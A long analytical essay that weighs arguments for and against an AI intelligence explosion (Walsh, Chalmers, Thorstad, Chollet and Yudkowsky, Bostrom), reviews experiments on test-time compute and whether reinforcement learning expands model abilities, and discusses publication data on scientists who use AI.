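In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) compared Walsh's six arguments with similar ones from his own 2015 work and then tried to answer both sets.

| Walsh's argument | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|
| Speed alone does not bring intelligence | Nobody has tested a sped-up dog, and speed does give computers new uses |
| Human intelligence is not a special threshold | It may be, because a person with unlimited time could compute anything a computer can |
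| Skill at a task is not skill at improving oneself | A machine that surpassed people at everything would surpass them at AI research |
| Improvements bring diminishing returns | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit |
| Intelligence has limits | They may be too far away to matter |
| No amount of progress makes unsolvable problems solvable | Plenty of solvable problems remain at every level of difficulty |

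Yampolskiy called the close match between the two sets of arguments a successful replication. But both writers drew on the same literature, including Chalmers, so their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

His evidence about the dog is also weak. He pointed out that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a person missing most of their brain can have nearly normal abilities. The second example shows how much damage a human brain can survive, not what a dog's brain could learn. He added that most IQ tests are timed, so thinking faster would raise a person's score. This shows that the tests reward speed, but not that extra speed would let someone solve a problem they had failed to solve without a time limit.

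His example from computing is better. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but could do so if it ran fast enough. The extra speed would give it a new practical ability, which contradicts the claim that computers resemble the dog.

### Fixed designs and changing designs

Extra speed helps a fixed design only if the design contains a procedure that gives better answers the longer it runs. A dog's brain seems to have no such procedure for chess, but a chess program's search through possible moves is one. Chess is therefore an awkward example for Walsh, since faster search made chess machines much stronger. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, who shares Walsh's scepticism, cites a survey in which ratings at chess and Go rose steadily as computing power grew exponentially.

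People can also follow written instructions, a general procedure that dogs lack. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions before each move, and a person who knows the program needs a minute to work through each position by hand. One move would take nearly two years. Running a million times faster, the same person would make it in a minute, and could beat opponents who would easily beat them in an ordinary game. The win would come from speed alone, although someone would still have to invent the program.

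The dog argument is weaker still when the faster process changes the design. Yampolskiy thought it might take millions of years of evolution to produce a dog with human intelligence. If a computer could simulate a breeding population of dogs a million times faster than real time, always selecting the cleverest, it would complete a million years of evolution in a year. Chalmers notes that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a process can create minds far more capable than anything it started with.

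Learning programs also change as they run. A well-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In three days of games against itself, AlphaGo Zero learned to play far better than any person. Fast hardware made this practical, because the same training would have taken more than eight years on hardware a thousand times slower.

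Walsh's argument does hold against plans that keep the design fixed. Chalmers accepts a version of it for brain emulation, in which a computer reproduces a human brain in detail. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation would not be more intelligent, so people would need another method to go further. Today's AI models lie between the dog and the chess program in how much they gain from extra time. Researchers can give one model more time and measure how much its performance improves on each task.

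### The proportionality assumption

Research on better minds leads to an intelligence explosion only if each new mind is sufficiently better than the last. Chalmers states this condition as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls the first system more intelligent than any person AI₁, its designers AI₀, the system it designs AI₂, and so on. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, it can design an AI₂ that is 10% more intelligent than itself.

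If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers points out that the thesis therefore needs to hold for only one kind of system, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence, which he describes as being as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument works for any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming skill, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Other abilities would improve only as far as they depend on that one. Chalmers thinks such dependence is more plausible for science than for happiness.

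He offers little evidence for the thesis. His main example is that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many generations. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but could not have designed a computer. Turing's machines also didn't design anything themselves. Thorstad's objections remove most of the support for the thesis, but they don't show it is false.

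A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. A "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers would also be better at teaching teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form cannot guarantee an explosion. Unlike teachers, AI designers can change the learner itself as well as the lessons. That difference is relevant, but how much it helps is an empirical question.

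Walsh objected that skill at a task does not imply skill at improving oneself. In 2016 he could point out that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning. People had made every improvement to the algorithms then, but that is no longer true. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has found better training algorithms, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These cases contradict Walsh's claim that AI systems do not improve AI, but they don't show that the improvements are proportional.

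*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) raises a more radical objection. It argues that, under its assumptions, no system can design one more intelligent than itself, though several designers working together might manage it. Its result concerns the facts that idealised agents can list, not what a real machine can do in a limited time. People have often built programs that surpass them in that practical sense, as the programmers of chess machines did.

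### Shrinking gains

If each gain is smaller than the last, the outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink. In the following examples, a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and its first redesign adds 0.1.

| Gain from each redesign | After 10 redesigns | After 50 | After 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 | none |
| Always 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | none |
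| 0.1, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.52 | none |
| 0.1, then half the previous gain each time | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.2 |

Walsh used the halving pattern to show that a machine could improve itself infinitely often without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. In his example, its intelligence never more than doubles, which is true if the first gain is half the starting level, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The total gain is always twice the first one, so the limit depends on the size of the first gain. If the first redesign tripled the machine's intelligence, the limit would be five times the starting level.

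Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised the same objection against Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his argument requires every gain to be at least a fixed size, so McDermott would have to show that this premise is false. This reply defends the argument's logic but doesn't establish how fast gains would shrink in practice. Chalmers had described a series of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which levels off about 21% above the starting level.

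Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that shrinking gains do not always approach a ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, used in the third row of the table, grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the machine in that row would need more than 12,000 redesigns to double its intelligence, which is nothing like an explosion.

Faster machines would finish each redesign sooner but would not change the totals in the table. If a speed explosion fit infinitely many redesigns into four years, a machine whose gains halve with each redesign would still stop at 1.2. Conversely, if gains stayed at 10% but every redesign took two years, a hundredfold increase would take 98 years.

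*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for each round of improvement the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, intelligence cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. If it shrinks towards zero fast enough, intelligence can become infinite in a finite time even with a constant gain per round. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, but shorter rounds would let a machine reach a given level sooner, provided the gains were large enough for it to reach that level at all.

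### Why gains might shrink

Walsh took one reason from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who described a "complexity brake" in 2011. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. Allen and Greaves expected this to happen in the study of human thought. Walsh added that even exponentially improving AI could fall behind if the difficulty of its problems grew even faster.

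The brake resembles Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, which has some support from patent records. But the brake applies most directly to people who try to build AI by first understanding the mind. Chalmers argues that designers may not need this understanding, because artificial evolution and machine learning can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program. AI systems might also acquire existing knowledge more easily than people do, since they can copy what they know. Even so, progress could slow if the next improvement is harder to find.

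In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to show with a simulation that gains from research shrink. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Each researcher in turn had 100 units of effort and chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with it. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

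Chollet concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially. He then modelled an AI that works faster as it learns, but where each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed levels off, and its rate of progress falls towards zero as its discoveries keep losing value.

Chollet's conclusion follows from his assumption of exponential decline, which his own figures support poorly. In an exponential decline, the value falls by the same percentage each time, but in his figures it fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second and by only 21% from the second to the third. The pool of discoveries was also finite, so it had to run out. Chollet accepted that progress could speed up at first if there were many large discoveries to make, and that new fields create more discoveries to make. He had no data on the values and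 costs of real discoveries, and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

### The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence depends on the whole situation, including body, upbringing and culture. In his view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in "A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion".

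Chollet first denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns at all. Someone who considered every sequence of coin tosses equally likely would see 1,000 heads in a row and still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. A rule devised by Thomas Bayes, known as Laplace's rule, instead estimates the chance of heads as

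(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After 1,000 heads, this rule gives 99.9%. It works well for coins with any bias and loses little when the coin is fair. So some methods can be more general than others in a world with regularities, such as the real one. Chollet's theorem is correct but has no bearing on whether machines could become more generally capable than people.

Chollet also argued that if brains were the main source of problem-solving power, the people with the highest IQs would have extraordinary control over the world, which they do not. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar. Nobody has one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, so we can learn little about such a mind by comparing people. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had seen only chimpanzees could have concluded that no animal would reach the Moon.

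Chollet also argued that a whole civilisation, not any individual, develops AI, so no single AI could design a better one. Yudkowsky objected that single systems have already surpassed what civilisation achieved in particular fields. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. Even one person can sometimes outdo a crowd, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated online, led by four chess masters.

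Games are a favourable case, however, because a Go program can play millions of games quickly and cheaply, and the rules determine who won. Computers can also check answers to some problems in mathematics and programming, but a medical researcher has to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Yudkowsky asked why a general AI could not learn scientific reasoning as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. One possible answer is that feedback in science is often slow and expensive.

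Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold. A 50-fold increase would still refute Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, but neither of them had data.

Chollet and Yudkowsky came closest to disagreeing about facts when they discussed the history of progress. Chollet said that systems which improve themselves, including science, progress roughly linearly. Yudkowsky called this false because world GDP has grown exponentially. He agreed that science has recently made roughly linear progress, but blamed bureaucracy more than the difficulty of the problems.

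GDP growth is poor evidence against diminishing returns, because research effort was expanding too, but it contradicts Chollet's stronger claim that bottlenecks always prevent exponential growth. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet did not prove an intelligence explosion impossible, but not that one is likely. Yudkowsky says at the outset that he isn't trying to make the whole case for one.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

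Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that accelerating growth would follow. Intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, whereas in one of Bostrom's models it does so in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

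His first reason is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed. But large accelerations have happened before. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. These precedents make another acceleration less extraordinary, though none resembles growth within months.

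Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the fall in research productivity for computer chips and drugs, and argues that the problems themselves cause it, so AIs doing research would face it too. This is probably right, but progress can still accelerate if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Some estimates of r for AI software are above 1 and others are below it.

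Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time comes from steps that nobody can speed up, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. This limit holds for a fixed program, but a designer might find a different program that avoids the slow steps. Thorstad anticipates this objection. He argues that an explosion requires designers to overcome every major bottleneck, and that factories, mines and power stations will not become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

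His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if they use too much power. Hutter agrees that physics rules out infinite growth, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the limits that the world could change completely before computers reach them. Physical limits are therefore a stronger argument against an endless explosion than against a large one.

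Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The survey he cites found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reserves.

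### His reply to Bostrom

Bostrom described the growth of machine intelligence with the following ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If machines do the design work and their effort is proportional to their intelligence, constant recalcitrance makes intelligence grow exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth, with intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time, by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent then needs half the effort for each further unit.

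Bostrom based this on Moore's law and advances in software, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, citing the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured. Bostrom had in effect made the same assumption as Romer, which the chip data contradict.

Thorstad then says that the recalcitrance of hardware has increased. That would be true if recalcitrance meant the effort needed for each doubling, but Bostrom defines it as the effort needed for each additional unit. Guzey and colleagues' figures imply that the effort per added transistor fell about 64,000-fold. The growth equation with β at 0.2 implies that recalcitrance falls almost as fast as he assumed. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still produce an explosion.

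The better objection is that intelligence is not proportional to the number of transistors. If intelligence rises by a fixed amount each time that number doubles, each gain requires twice as many added transistors as the one before, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, has risen steeply.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Designers might quickly improve the first brain emulations, give AI systems more to read or run them on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to expect gains large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. He says that an AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and it has "only taken us so far". This reply is hasty, because no person has read the whole library, and one mind that had might see connections that specialists miss. Bostrom also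 suggested that one clever insight into software might be enough, or that an AI might begin to improve quickly once its general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad fairly objects that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without giving evidence for it.

### The choice of scale

Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially depends partly on how one measures it. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers notes that his own argument would fail on some scales. Thorstad's evidence from chess has this problem because he uses Elo ratings, in which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten (counting a draw as half a win). If every doubling of computing power added 60 points, ten doublings would add 600. The rating would rise linearly with the number of doublings, but the odds against an opponent who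 was equally matched at the start would go from 1:1 to about 32:1.

The relevant measure for self-improvement is how much better a machine becomes at designing its successor. Researchers can measure this without agreeing on a scale for intelligence in general, and neither scale is the true one. Once they fix a scale, most of the disputed premises become empirical questions.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence that would test it |
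|---|---|---|
| A machine that only gets faster is no more intelligent | Definition | None |
| More time would not help a given machine with a given task | Empirical | Give the same machine more time |
| A better AI designer produces a proportionally better successor | Empirical | Compare the improvements that successive AI systems make |
| Each improvement is half the last | Empirical | The same comparison over several generations |
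| Harder ideas outweigh the growth in automated research | Empirical | Estimates of r |
| Experiments or factories will hold progress back | Empirical | Vary the number of AI researchers while holding other resources fixed |

Estimates of r do not test proportionality, even though both concern AI that improves AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that many recent models measure how efficiently AI uses computers, so they describe an "efficiency explosion", in which a fixed stock of computers does more and more work of the same quality. It suggests that an efficiency explosion may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on becoming more intelligent. It also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If a quantity A starts at 2 and grows at the rate A · log(A), it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after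 two and 1.1 million after three, but it always remains finite. Evidence against Bostrom's model, in which intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months, would therefore not rule out growth that keeps accelerating.

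## Experiments that give the same AI model more time

Researchers can test the dog argument on an AI model by giving it more time. They keep its weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed and increase its test-time compute, the computing power it uses to answer a question. The model should improve if it was failing for lack of time, but not if, like the dog, it lacks the ability however long it has.

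Researchers use the extra compute in two main ways. With longer reasoning, the model writes more intermediate steps before it answers, and later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. With repeated sampling, the model starts over many times. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.

### Repeated sampling and pass@k

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

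pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

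Two models with the same ordinary score can differ in pass@k averaged over many problems. Suppose models A and B both get 1% of their attempts right on a set of 100 problems. Model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves one problem and never solves the others. After 100 attempts at each problem, A will have solved about 63 problems and B only one.

To estimate pass@k, researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c successes and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would include a success:

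pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten attempts succeeded, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

### Checking the answers

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models that are now old.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairs to real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
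| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts at each problem, a much weaker model solved more of the software problems than the best system of the time, which solved 43% with one attempt at each. The Pythia models never solved any of the programming problems, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

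These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, but a user also has to know which one. Unit tests can identify a working program and a proof checker can identify a valid proof, but mathematics word problems have no such tool. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly by the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One method took the most common answer, so it will miss a correct answer that appears only once in 1,000 attempts. The others used a second model to score the answers, but its scores were not accurate enough.

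Automatic checks are also sometimes wrong. About 11% of the software problems had tests that could pass code on one run and fail the same code on another. In 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Thinking time against model size

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small model given more time could match a larger one. The small model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, attempted 500 competition mathematics problems. It either revised its own answers repeatedly or searched through possible solutions, guided by a second model that scored each step. The larger model was about 14 times larger and answered without extra time.

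To make the comparison fair, both models had the same total compute for training and use. A larger model costs more to train, so the small one can spend the savings on thinking. It can multiply its compute per question by

M + 3(M − 1) / U

where M is how many times larger the rival is, and U is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it read in training. With M at 14, the small model gets about 258 times as much compute per question if U is 0.16, but only about 16 times as much if U is 22.

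Extra thinking generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, especially when U was low. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues graded difficulty by how often the small model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest questions were those that this model almost never solved. When the model revised its answers repeatedly, it changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. It therefore needed a way to choose among its revisions, just as repeated sampling needs a way to choose among attempts.

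A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that a model with 1 billion parameters could outscore one with 405 billion on the same kind of problem if it used a well-chosen search strategy. A second model again scored the small model's steps, so the result came from the two models together.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In 2025, pass@k became the main evidence in a dispute about whether reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning models, gives them new abilities. In this training, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks the answers, and the model is adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way do far better on a single attempt. They may have gained new abilities, or they may only be solving more reliably the problems they used to solve occasionally. In the second case, the training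 saves time, but the model could have solved the same problems without it by making more attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models usually solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

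Longer training widened the gap, as these results on a separate set of mathematics problems show.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. But in their own results, models trained with Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms they compared, scored about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. After short training, models seem to solve about the same range of problems as their base models.

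Guessing is a serious concern at such large values of k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

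By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) solved more problems than its base model at every value of k. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Reinforcement learning may have trouble taking a model past the base model's limits because of how it learns. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as a way past these limits.

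### ProRL and later replies

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in a 2025 paper on ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. They held that training can greatly extend what a model can do in areas where the base model is weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ProRL, later tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Their results on puzzles varied widely.

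| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 100% | 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% | 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 35% | 49% (16,384) |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% (1,024) |

The Boxnet results support Liu's side, and the leg-counting results support Yue's. Across 3,404 questions of all kinds, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these differences will be due to luck, since a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 44% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. But luck should produce gains about as often as losses, so it does not explain why losses outnumber gains by more than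 three to one.

DeepSeek had already distilled the "base" model in this comparison from DeepSeek-R1, which got much of its skill from reinforcement learning.

Tool use might be an exception, because some tasks need several steps in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must look up who directed the film, then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help unless it already knows part of the answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The trained version solved 81 and the base version solved 77. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84.

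Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do. Five questions gained and one lost is little evidence for that claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Sixty-four attempts is also too few to rule out a low success rate, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all of them more often than not.

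Two other 2026 papers examined what the training changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a small model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) found that training nearly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems, from 10% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored about the same, 61.6% and 61.4%.

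They then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The trained model also often used the word "Wait", but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points more than halved its score, so the trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check.

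The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model. Zhang and colleagues are less sure that the hybrid beat the base model, because the margin of error for that comparison includes zero. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning can teach useful choices even when the trained model doesn't solve a wider range of problems.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that training mostly sharpens skills the base model already has, but may add new ones at the edge of its competence. That fits most of these results. However, the models in these experiments are far weaker than the AI systems that have solved open mathematical problems, and companies may train those systems for much longer and on a wider range of tasks.

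### Where longer thinking stops helping

A crude way to make a model think longer is to replace its signal that it has finished with the word "Wait". In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), this raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, before the gains levelled off. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier findings that each problem has its own best range of thinking lengths, beyond which accuracy drops substantially and the model may start to write incoherent text.

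One reason is that models do not always recognise a correct answer when they reach it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that they often find the right answer, keep going and then abandon it. This happens more often because their logic drifts than because they make arithmetic mistakes. The point at which extra thinking becomes harmful also depends on training. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), R1-32B benefited from extra thinking for longer than s1-32B, a model of the same size.

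Agents that can act and see the results can make good use of much more time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models from several generations with inference budgets far larger than usual.

| Benchmark | Where the gains levelled off |
|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | Within the usual 16,000 tokens, for all six models |
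| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Never before the usual 64,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) and cybersecurity challenges | Often still rising at the largest budgets tested |

According to the news site The Decoder, AISI says extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and very little when feedback is missing or delayed. The benefit also depends on the kind of reasoning. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several mental skills, raising the thinking budget from low to medium helped more than twice as much on spatial and intuitive problems as on problems about constraints.

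In the AISI study, newer models started to succeed with smaller budgets and, except on HealthBench, improved faster as compute increased. AISI had seen the same difference between generations in cybersecurity tests published in March 2026. A faster computer therefore helps a better model more, so the effects of speed and design cannot simply be added together.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a seemingly conflicting result. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million gave two models almost no benefit on cybersecurity tasks. But one of them ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder set, so doubling the limit may not have been enough to show whether it could solve them.

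### The dog argument and the limits of a failed test

Whether a model resembles the dog, in gaining nothing from more time, depends on the task. On programming problems, Pythia did no better with 10,000 attempts than with one. On software repairs, DeepSeek's model went from solving 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, using the same weights. A computer 250 times faster could make all those attempts in the time of one, and tests would show which repairs worked. Speed alone would then let the model fix software that it could not have fixed within the original time limit.

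With unlimited time, almost any language model would pass, because a model normally gives every token some chance, however small, and so would eventually write any answer. Many experiments exclude very unlikely tokens, though, which can reduce the chance of a particular answer to exactly zero. A program that typed at random would also eventually write any answer, so the number of attempts needed is what distinguishes skill from luck. If the random program chose among 50,000 tokens, it would need about 10^47 attempts on average to produce a particular answer ten tokens long.

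A model that fails in a limited number of attempts may therefore still be able to solve the problem. After n straight failures, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures still allow a success rate of up to 0.037%, or roughly one in 2,700. Their base model solved none of the dice puzzles in four attempts and all of them in 8,192. A different prompt or a new tool might also have raised its chances.

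A failed test does show that the model can't do the task at that cost, and the acceptable cost depends on the task. A million attempts at one cent each would cost $10,000, which is far too much for a school exercise but cheap for an important theorem, as long as a proof checker can find the one attempt that worked.

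## Surveys and publication data on scientists who use AI

AI models gain most from extra time when a program can check their answers within seconds. Most scientific hypotheses take far longer to check, so scientists who use AI to write papers and propose hypotheses faster may not make discoveries any faster. Publication records and surveys give some evidence about whether they do.

### Output and range in the natural sciences

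The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to focus on scientists who use AI as a tool.

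The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using articles from AI journals and conferences as examples. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, its F1 score was 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found, and its maximum is 1. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are much older than ChatGPT, though language models also appeared. If scientists used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract, their paper was counted as non-AI.

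Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Selection could explain much of this. The study counts scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with ten papers a 7% chance, even if AI helped neither of them. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't account for differences that emerge later. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

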